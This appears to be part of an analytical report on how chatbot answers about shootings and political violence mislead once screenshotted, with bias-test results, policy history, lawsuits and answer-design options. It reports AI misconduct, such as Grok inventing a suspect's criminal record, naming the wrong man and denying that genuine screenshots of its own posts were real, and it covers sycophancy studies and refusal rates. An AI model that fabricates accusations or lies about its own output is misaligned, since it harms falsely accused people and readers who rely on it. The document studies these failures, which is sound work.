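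Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives more specific guidance. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would accept. Anthropic puts these instructions in Claude's system prompt and also trains Claude to have character traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as either conservative or liberal.

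That trait could conflict with accuracy. If an attacker left a clearly partisan manifesto, an accurate summary will please one side, and some readers will take the summary as evidence of Claude's politics. Anthropic separately requires factual accuracy on every topic, so Claude should presumably report the manifesto anyway.

The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats a trait in the guidance about respecting "traditional values and institutions" as evidence that Anthropic was adapting Claude to current US political demands. However, Anthropic has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. Political pressure may therefore better explain why the company publicised the work in late 2025 than why it began the work.

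### How a paired-prompt test works

A paired-prompt test compares a chatbot's answers to the same request made from each political side. Anthropic's published example concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A pair about political violence might be requests for two persuasive essays, one arguing that Democratic politicians' rhetoric encourages attacks and the other arguing the same about Republicans. If the first essay has three detailed paragraphs and the second is a short list of bullet points, the chatbot gets a low score for even-handedness.

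Anthropic used 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and requests to evaluate evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. It also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the chatbot refused. Anthropic published these results in November 2025:

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
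| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic considers the top four models about equally even-handed. The comparison with GPT-5 is less certain, because Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed and GPT-5 with no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make a noticeable difference. However, Gemini came first without one.

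Having Claude grade its own answers is a concern, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the pairs as a check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The AI graders disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic explains in its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed even though one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

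A chatbot could score 100% for even-handedness while giving very one-sided answers, if it wrote an equally forceful essay for each party on request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers, which is reasonable when many of the prompts ask for an argument. But someone who sees a screenshot of one essay can't tell that Claude would have written the opposite essay just as willingly.

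The method also works poorly for factual disputes, in which the two sides may not deserve similar answers. Suppose a suspect's voter record lists him as a Republican. One user asks for evidence that he was a Democrat, and another asks for evidence that he was a Republican. An accurate chatbot should correct the first user and cite the record to the second. But the grader looks for similar depth and strength of evidence in both answers, and none of the three measures checks whether the answers are true, so the grader might penalise the chatbot for being right.

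Anthropic lists further limits. The test covers mainly US politics, and each conversation has only one short request, so it can't detect a chatbot that gives in after a user objects. The company also cautions that other measures of bias might give very different results. The Washington Post's test and the studies in which readers rated unlabelled answers did produce different rankings, and Grok did much worse in the reader studies than in Anthropic's test.

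### xAI's system prompts

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts online, with separate ones for the Grok app and the account that replies on X. In early July 2025 it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the second instruction on 8 July, after Grok had posted antisemitic replies. Later that month, it told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

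For questions about current events, the July instructions also asked Grok to find varied sources representing all parties. This could help with a dispute over police conduct, where each side has witnesses and video. But in the first hours after a shooting, it might lead Grok to collect rumours from the left and right. The instruction about media bias is also hard to apply to a motive, because Grok has to decide whether a newspaper is reporting the motive or giving a subjective viewpoint.

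Publishing Grok's prompts lets outsiders connect changes in its answers with changes in its instructions, as The New York Times did, although the published history has not always been complete. OpenAI pledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. Outsiders would find that hard to verify without seeing the messages.

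### Google and Meta

Google has relied more on refusals. In December 2023 it announced that it would limit which election questions its chatbot would answer, and it extended the restriction to more countries the following year. Under Google's policy guidelines, the Gemini app should also avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. The guideline doesn't deal specifically with crime, but a false accusation of murder could endanger the person named.

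After the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, Meta programmed its chatbot, Meta AI, not to answer questions about the shooting. Joel Kaplan, then the company's vice president of global policy, said Meta preferred this to giving people incorrect information. Users complained that the chatbot was suppressing the story. Meta later let the chatbot answer, and in a few cases it denied that the shooting had happened. Kaplan acknowledged that Meta should have updated the answers sooner.

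A blanket refusal prevents false answers only while it lasts, and some people will see it as political. OpenAI's rules would have allowed the chatbot to confirm that the shooting happened and say that the motive was unknown.

Meta has since moved away from refusals. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading AI models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of contentious issues. Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% in an earlier model to below 2%. Seven months later, Anthropic measured a 9% refusal rate for Llama 4. The two companies used different questions, and Anthropic's included requests for persuasive essays and jokes, so both figures may be right.

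### The executive order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

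A chatbot that followed the first principle would tell people when police had not established a motive. The second is harder to apply because each side tends to regard its own account of political violence as factual and the other's as partisan. The order also identifies diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of ideology, so a company worried about federal contracts might put more effort into avoiding answers that seem left-wing than ones that seem right-wing.

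The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies heavily on documentation, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses, and on a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The order applies only to what the government buys, not to ChatGPT's answers to the public or Grok's posts on X, though a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers.

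Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's even-handedness scores four months after the order and said the company's effort went "well beyond the typical marketing language". A good score could help a company sell to the government. But a chatbot can score well on Anthropic's test and still name the wrong gunman, which would be a failure of truth-seeking.

### Defamation claims over false accusations of crime

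People have also taken companies to court when chatbots accused them of crimes. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could make mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim. Walters also had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

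Some of this reasoning might not apply to a viral screenshot. The journalist in the Walters case saw the warnings and soon established that the claim was false, but someone who sees a cropped image may see no warning. Damage is also much easier to show if many people believe the accusation and threaten the person named. However, the person who posted the screenshot shares responsibility for spreading it, and a court would still have to decide whether the AI company was at fault.

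Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August and agreed to consult him on political bias in its AI. Starbuck sued Google that October over other false accusations, including one of sexual assault.

The chatbot accusation most like those that follow shootings led to a privacy complaint rather than a defamation suit. ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children, and mixed the story with accurate details about his family and home town. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to act, arguing that European law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Such a complaint doesn't require proof of damage to reputation, so it might suit someone if few people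 had heard the chatbot's accusation.

### What the documents contain about screenshots

Neither OpenAI's report on political bias nor Anthropic's mentions screenshots, public quotation or answers read out of context. Both companies graded complete answers. Anthropic does consider one later use of Claude's words, as it has trained Claude to avoid rhetoric that people could use in "political ads or propaganda". That concerns text written to persuade, so it probably doesn't cover a factual answer that someone crops to win an argument.

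OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec includes among its examples of execution errors "potentially damaging information about a person that may get amplified through social media". Grok's invented criminal record for the Idaho suspect fits this description. OpenAI suggests avoiding mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users enough information to decide for themselves. These remedies would help the person who asked more than someone who later saw only part of the answer. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version has a new list of risks that replaces execution errors with a broader category of model failures.

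OpenAI also tells its models not to mislead third parties, which would include people reading a screenshot of an answer. But its rule against withholding important information refers only to the user's understanding, so an answer can satisfy that rule and still mislead readers once someone crops it. The 2025 advice on uncertainty makes this easier because it lets a model put a caveat either next to the claim it qualifies or at the end of the answer, where it is easiest to cut off.

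## Whether companies should write answers that will be screenshotted

AI companies already worry about screenshots, but mainly about embarrassing ones. In May 2024, Willison wrote in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* that he had heard AI companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose biggest risk is that someone will share a picture of a silly answer. A company can avoid embarrassment by making its chatbot say less. That doesn't help people who see a cropped answer about a shooting, because they need the visible part to be accurate on its own.

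### How screenshots mislead readers

People have ordinary reasons for posting screenshots. Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2026), in *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots*, point out that a link to an X post shows little more than a web address on Facebook, while an image shows the whole post. People also save images in case the original disappears. The post in which Perplexity's bot called the shooting of Charlie Kirk a "hypothetical scenario" did disappear, according to CBS News.

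A screenshot of a chatbot's answer can still mislead readers if it hides the question, leaves out a caveat, shows one answer picked from many, shows an outdated answer, or is forged.

When a post leaves out the question, readers also can't see the chatbot's settings. In July 2024 a Community Notes contributor complained that someone had posted a Grok answer without mentioning that Grok was in "fun mode", a humorous setting. According to the note, which Birdwatch Archive (2024) preserves, several users had asked Grok the same question in normal mode and got a different answer.

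*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models on moral judgments, preferences and open debates. The models generally agreed more with a position when the question's wording nudged them towards it than when it nudged them away. A screenshot of only the last answer in a conversation hides any pressure that came before it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that asking "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer, and that models defer more to an opinion when the user presents it as their own.

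Even the sources a chatbot cites can depend on who seems to be asking. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), researchers asked chatbots about claims either as a fact-checker or as someone who already believed them. This had a small but statistically significant effect on the credibility of the sources cited, though the choice of chatbot had a larger effect.

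A caveat at the end of an answer is easy to leave out. Grok's June 2025 answer about political violence began with the finding that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly, and ended with a caution about possible media bias. The New World's coverage quoted the finding but paraphrased the caution. That is normal journalism, but a screenshot of the quotation would not include the caution.

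People also drop caveats when they retell things in their own words. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared about 800 findings from scientific papers with reports of them in news stories and tweets. About a third of the tweets expressed more certainty than the paper, and two thirds made the finding more general. However, roughly a quarter of all the reports expressed less certainty. Raters often disagreed about how certain a sentence was, and there seems to be no comparable study of cropped chatbot answers.

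Outdated answers are a particular problem after an attack. Engadget reported that Grok at first described the video of Kirk's shooting as a meme but acknowledged his death by the next morning. Without a date, a screenshot of the first answer looks as current as one of the second. Newer answers aren't always better. Full Fact found that Grok had invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the quotation but denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

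Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of its trial. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims. Readers of a screenshot have similar difficulty judging an answer if the image doesn't show which model wrote it.

Google's *AI Overviews*, a post written soon after the company launched AI summaries in US search results, describes "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some seemed to show Google giving dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy or leaving dogs in cars. Google recommended checking screenshots by repeating the search, but this doesn't work if the answer has changed. One of its summaries misidentified a man after Kirk's shooting but no longer did so by the next morning, so anyone who repeated the search then would have wrongly concluded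 that a screenshot of the error was fake.

A fake screenshot of a chatbot's post is more believable when the chatbot has recently behaved badly. In July 2025, a Community Notes contributor flagged a screenshot of a supposed Grok post as fake, the day after Grok made what the contributor called "wild statements" (Birdwatch Archive, 2025). Chatbots can also help make forgeries. Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News* describes how the German newsroom CORRECTIV got ChatGPT to produce a false news article that looked like a browser screenshot.

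Readers cannot rely on a chatbot to authenticate a screenshot. In July 2025 Grok answered a question about Elon Musk's dealings with Jeffrey Epstein as though it were Musk. The post disappeared about a day later, and Grok began telling users that genuine screenshots of it were fake, according to Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts*. Grok made the opposite mistake with a supposed post by Musk, which it said "likely existed and was deleted". Musk replied that he had never written it, according to Mediaite's *‘FFS!’ Musk Forced to Shut Down Wild Claim*.

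Fakes also give people an excuse to reject real evidence, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". A report in the AI Incident Database gives the example of accounts that baselessly dismissed the video of Kirk's shooting as AI-generated. Someone embarrassed by a real chatbot answer can likewise dismiss a screenshot of it as fake.

### Picking one answer from many

Suppose a user wants a chatbot to support one side, and each answer does so with probability q. If the answers are independent, the probability that none of n answers supports that side is (1 − q)^n, so the user gets at least one that does with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. If one answer in ten supports that side, ten tries produce at least one about 65% of the time, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35.

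| Chance that a single answer helps | 3 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 31% | 67% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The last row uses Grok's record on the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport before a Community Note appeared. One person is unlikely to ask 100 times, but a crowd easily can, as it did under that post. According to DFRLab, the user who posted the video had challenged people to check it with Grok, then tagged Grok and got an answer that contradicted the claim. Grok still confirmed the claim in answers to other people.

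Chatbots are often far more consistent than this. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), several chatbots repeatedly scored presidents' actions as good or bad. Two runs on the same day gave scores with opposite signs in under 1% of cases for the Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini. If all the actions were equally likely to produce a stray answer, a 4% disagreement rate would mean about 2% of Gemini's answers were strays (2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.04), as in the first row of the table. More likely, the reversals came mostly from a few borderline actions where a user could get either answer quite easily.

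*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) also found highly consistent answers, though consistency varied with the wording of the question. Researchers asked the two models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each in the original wording and in five rephrased versions. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, a measure that might miss a reversed verdict in an otherwise identical paragraph. Scientists have also studied bird flu for years, while the first reports about a gunman may be an hour old.

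The formula overstates the danger if the tries aren't independent. A chatbot that finds the same police statement every time will keep giving the same answer, so asking again adds nothing. But users who reword the question after each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because rewording also raises q.

A screenshot is much weaker evidence than it seems if the poster selected which answer to share. Suppose a chatbot confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A single unselected answer is nine times as likely to confirm a true claim as a false one. If the poster was willing to ask ten times and share only a confirmation, they would almost certainly get one for a true claim and would get one 65% of the time for a false claim, so the ratio falls from nine to about 1.5. A reader who began with even odds should be 90% sure of the claim after an unselected confirmation but only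 61% sure after a selected one.

Readers of a screenshot rarely know how many times someone asked the chatbot before getting that answer. On X, they can at least look for Grok's other replies under the same post. But if someone asks a private chatbot ten times and shares the one answer that helps their argument, the other nine conversations stay in their account.

### The same answer written two ways

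Imagine that a gunman attacks a fair in the invented town of Marlow Creek one afternoon. By 6 p.m. the sheriff has announced two deaths and an arrest but named nobody. People on X accuse a local electrician, whom they call a registered Democrat. Someone then asks a chatbot why a Democrat attacked the fair.

A chatbot might ordinarily answer, "The Marlow Creek gunman was a local electrician and registered Democrat who had posted angry messages about the governor. The attack appears to have been politically motivated. However, police have not confirmed his identity, and early reports can be wrong."

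A version written for screenshots might read: "As of 6 p.m. on 3 May, police had not named the Marlow Creek gunman, so nobody has established that he was a Democrat. The sheriff said at 5:20 p.m. that two people had died and a man was in custody. Posts on X accuse a local man, but no official or news report supports them. The gunman's motive is unknown."

The second answer is just over 300 characters long, about 50 more than the first. It would fit in a public reply, since Grok often answers on X in under 450 characters, according to PBS (2025).

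When cropped to their first sentences, the two answers are almost the same length. The first answer accuses the electrician without expressing any doubt. The second keeps the time, the lack of an official name and the problem with the question, but loses the deaths, the arrest, the sheriff as a source and the warning about the posts.

Suppose police name a different man the next morning, and his voter record lists no party. The first cropped sentence is now a false accusation that may still be circulating. The second still accurately describes what police had announced by 6 p.m. on 3 May, and readers can see from its date that it may be old.

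If police name the electrician, the first answer will have pointed its user to the right man about 12 hours early. The second will look slow, and an opponent could post it as evidence that the chatbot was protecting Democrats.

The rewritten sentence also ends with "he was a Democrat". On a narrow screen those words could fall on their own line, and someone could crop the screenshot to that line. Ending the sentence with "so his party is unknown" would remove the risk but make it harder for readers to tell what the user had asked.

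### Seven design options

No published test seems to have used screenshots of chatbot answers about a violent crime. The closest evidence comes from people reading complete answers, usually from their own chats.

| Design option | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Date and status in the claim's own sentence | Hedges on right and wrong answers, but not dates |
| Disputed premise restated | Nothing directly |
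| A source beside each claim | Several designs, in complete answers |
| Established facts kept apart from allegations | Nothing directly |
| No suspect named before official confirmation | Nothing directly |
| Share link to the whole conversation | Nothing directly, though companies offer links |
| Visible corrections | Self-correction during a conversation |

An app may display the time above an answer, but a crop can remove it, so the sentence itself has to give the date. It also has to give the status of the claim, such as "police have not confirmed". Chatbots may not add these details unprompted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models favoured decisive answers over expressions of uncertainty. In one study it covers, models were less likely to explain probabilities in more severe scenarios, and a mass shooting is an extremely severe one.

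A chatbot's source may also be provisional. In October 2025 Grok told users that the news channel MSNBC had passed off footage from 2017 as new. The footage was new, and the Community Note that Grok cited was only a proposal that had not passed the rating process. Senator Ted Cruz was among those who accused MSNBC of lying, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. He later deleted his post but had not issued a correction when the article appeared. If Grok had described the note as "proposed", readers would have had a reason to wait.

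The main risk is that people will quote a hedge as doubt about something true. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how hedges affect whether people accept an AI's answers. When the researchers hedged every wrong answer and no correct ones, acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. When the AI chose what to hedge, 13 of the 42 answers it hedged were correct, and acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong answers it didn't hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

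Wack and Warren cite similar evidence about misinformation in general, in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible. A chatbot that hedges everything could therefore lead readers to doubt what is true. Stating exactly what is missing would partly solve this. "Police had not named the gunman by 6 p.m." is harder to use against an established fact than "details remain unclear", and readers can tell that it no longer applies once police have named someone, at which point the chatbot should drop it.

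Stating uncertainty in plain words is probably safer than showing it with coloured highlighting or other visual markers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words increased people's overall agreement with the AI. Marking it on the relations between pieces of information made them less likely to click links or search the web. A screenshot might also show the colours without the explanation of what they mean.

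An answer that begins "No, that's false" could follow almost any question, so a dishonest poster can pair it with a different one. Restating the disputed claim in the answer makes clear which question it addresses. Grok did this after Melissa Hortman's killing, in a reply that Gizmodo quotes as beginning "The claim that".

Some people will first see a rumour in its correction. An answer can spread less of the rumour by correcting only the part that matters. The Marlow Creek answer mentions the alleged party, which the user asked about, but leaves out the electrician's trade, which would identify him in a small town.

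A screenshotted answer is easier to check if it names a source beside each claim. Readers can't click on a link in an image, but they can search for "sheriff's statement, 5:20 p.m." A source next to the claim is also more likely to survive cropping than a list at the end. Only about 30% of Grok's fact-checks name or link to a source. If Grok had been required to cite a court record for the Idaho suspect's supposed guilty plea, it would have had none to cite, although it could have invented one.

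Most experiments find that sources increase trust, which helps only if the claim is right. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers, first without and then with some kind of explanation. Sources increased trust more than other explanations did, but only on factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored sources on subjective ones. A source may therefore increase trust in a claim about a suspect's voter registration but do little for a claim about whose rhetoric was to blame.

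People often treat a citation as proof without opening it. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel they had to check the sources. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) valued having sources to click on but complained that checking them takes effort.

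The way a chatbot displays its sources can also affect whether people agree with it. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of displaying sources with a version that had no sources. The designs had little effect on how credible people found the chatbot, but a sidebar that kept the sources in view made people agree more with the claims. A company could therefore make its chatbot more persuasive without making it more accurate.

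A system that checks each claim against its source should be safer, because it can also flag mistakes. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a tool that highlights the data behind each statement in blue if the data support it and marks inconsistencies in red. People tended to rate correct statements as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. Software could check these statements because they were about a dataset, but it can rarely check a rumour about a gunman.

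Without such a check, a respectable source can make a false claim more convincing. After a train attack near Huntingdon in England in 2025, an AI summary in Google Lens described a fake image of an injured man as a still from a BBC report and linked to a real BBC article about the attack, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). A source can also be a fake with a familiar name. Futurism reports that the false accusation after Kirk's death began with an account impersonating a Fox station in Reno.

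Each allegation needs its own label, as in "posts on X accuse a local man". Putting "Confirmed" and "Unconfirmed" above two lists works well for someone who reads the whole answer, but if someone crops the image to one item from the unconfirmed list, the heading disappears and the allegation looks like a fact. In the conversations about Kirk's death, Gemini worked from a summary that separated confirmed facts from rumours, but the researchers didn't test whether the same separation helps readers.

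Critics might reasonably fear false balance, because a company that wants high scores on paired-prompt tests could be tempted to give a left-wing rumour and a right-wing rumour equal space. Sorting claims by the evidence for them avoids this.

**Naming suspects.** A rule against naming anyone before officials do would be easy for a company to explain, and it would have protected the retired banker whom Grok wrongly identified as Kirk's killer. But officials sometimes have reasons to withhold a name, especially if the shooter works for them. News organisations identified the immigration agent who shot Renee Good partly from court records, and a chatbot that waited for the government to name him might have refused to repeat accurate reporting.

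A better rule might allow a name once officials have given it, or once a news organisation has published it and explained how it was confirmed. The chatbot would have to retrieve the article first, since Grok cited nonexistent news reports about the banker. It should also avoid repeating someone's name to clear them. It can answer the question with "Police have named nobody", which doesn't make the name easier to find in a search.

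A share link to the whole conversation shows the question and any caveats that a screenshot left out, and a page on the company's website is harder to forge than an image. But the link can't show whether the user asked the same question in other conversations and got answers less useful to their argument. Zaki and colleagues' example of the bare X link on Facebook also suggests that many people will keep posting images whatever the companies offer. A company could let users export an image that always includes the question, the date and a short link. Forgers could copy the design, but readers could check the image against the linked conversation.

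*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) tested three ways of correcting a social chatbot called Drew. The chatbot kept more credibility when it corrected itself than when a web page or an expert corrected it. One participant wrote, "I didn't lose any trust in Drew." This removes one reason a company might have for hiding mistakes, though there are drawbacks to users trusting a chatbot that keeps making errors.

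According to Futurism, Grok's posts naming the wrong man after Kirk's death seem to have been deleted, while others claiming that Kirk had survived stayed up. Deleting a post limits further harm to the person accused, but it also prevents readers from checking a screenshot against the original and makes it easier to call a genuine screenshot fake. A company could instead remove only the name and add a dated correction, though the correction would reach only people who went back to the thread.

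### Who bears the cost

The main argument for designing answers this way is that a screenshot can hurt people other than the person who asked. The person who asked can see the whole answer and any warning, and can ask another question, but onlookers see only what the poster chose to include. Someone falsely accused of a shooting may never have used the chatbot, and can't prevent the harm by reading carefully.

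Writing answers with screenshots in mind can make them less useful to the person asking. At 6 p.m. on 3 May, a user in Marlow Creek might want the chatbot's best guess about the gunman and be able to treat it as a guess. Someone asking whether it's safe to go home needs to know that a man is in custody before learning that police haven't named him, so a fixed rule about first sentences would serve that person badly.

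The chatbot can avoid most of this drawback by answering the question first, in a sentence that can stand alone. "The sheriff said at 5:20 p.m. on 3 May that a man was in custody" is useful to a worried resident and would not mislead anyone if cropped. The only real loss is guesses about named people, which can do the most harm when they spread.

Another objection is that most answers never become screenshots, so companies would be making many answers slightly worse to prevent a rare problem. Whether this is right depends on how often users screenshot answers and how many people see each image, and nobody has published those numbers. If users screenshot one answer in 1,000 and each image reaches an average of 50,000 people, the average answer has 50 onlookers, and their interests should count for a lot. If users screenshot one answer in 100,000, the average falls to half an onlooker, and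 the asker's convenience matters more. Under either assumption, a single widely shared answer may be enough to seriously harm an accused person.

Companies might also respond by becoming evasive. A refusal is the least embarrassing answer for a company to have screenshotted, but it leaves the rumour unanswered. In its post on AI Overviews, Google promised to try not to show the summaries for hard news, but people still got them after Kirk's shooting. Even if such a policy worked, it would keep readers from learning what police had said. Companies can write for onlookers without refusing to answer, as the Marlow Creek rewrite does with three facts and one clear statement of what isn't known.

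No design can stop a determined person from cropping a sentence in half or typing a new one, but some people share misleading images without meaning to deceive. Zaki and colleagues note that the lines between a joke, an honest mistake and a deliberate attempt to mislead can be fuzzy, and that people later share fabricated images without realising they are fake. If the date is in the first sentence of an answer, someone who crops the answer to fit a phone screen will pass the date on. Removing the date would then take a deliberate edit, and anyone with the full answer could point out what is missing.

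### Public accounts and private chats

The argument is strongest for public chatbot accounts. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests to Grok were replies in existing threads, so at least one other person was usually in the conversation when it answered. A company that publishes answers there knows that strangers can read them, so it is reasonable to expect the answers to make sense to those strangers and to follow stricter rules on accusations than in a private conversation.

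Public replies are also short, which leaves little room for a separate caveat and makes it more important to put the date and status in the main sentence. But a public thread lets onlookers see the question, compare replies and check whether a screenshot matches the original, as long as nobody has deleted it.

In a private chat, the company doesn't know whether anyone else will see the answer. Most users probably want help understanding the news, and rewriting every political answer for an imagined audience would make the chatbot tedious. In private chats, the full set of rules would make sense only for a few kinds of statement, such as an accusation against a living person or a claim about an attacker's party in the first days after the attack. Users could still speculate with the chatbot, provided each guess about a named person contained the word "unconfirmed" or something equally hard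 to miss.

Onlookers can't consult the thread behind a private chat, so a link or an exported image containing the question would matter more for ChatGPT or Claude than for Grok on X. The company could also warn users when they press the share button if the answer is several days old or if the chatbot would now answer differently. Someone taking an ordinary screenshot would never see that warning, so the most important facts still have to be in the sentence itself.
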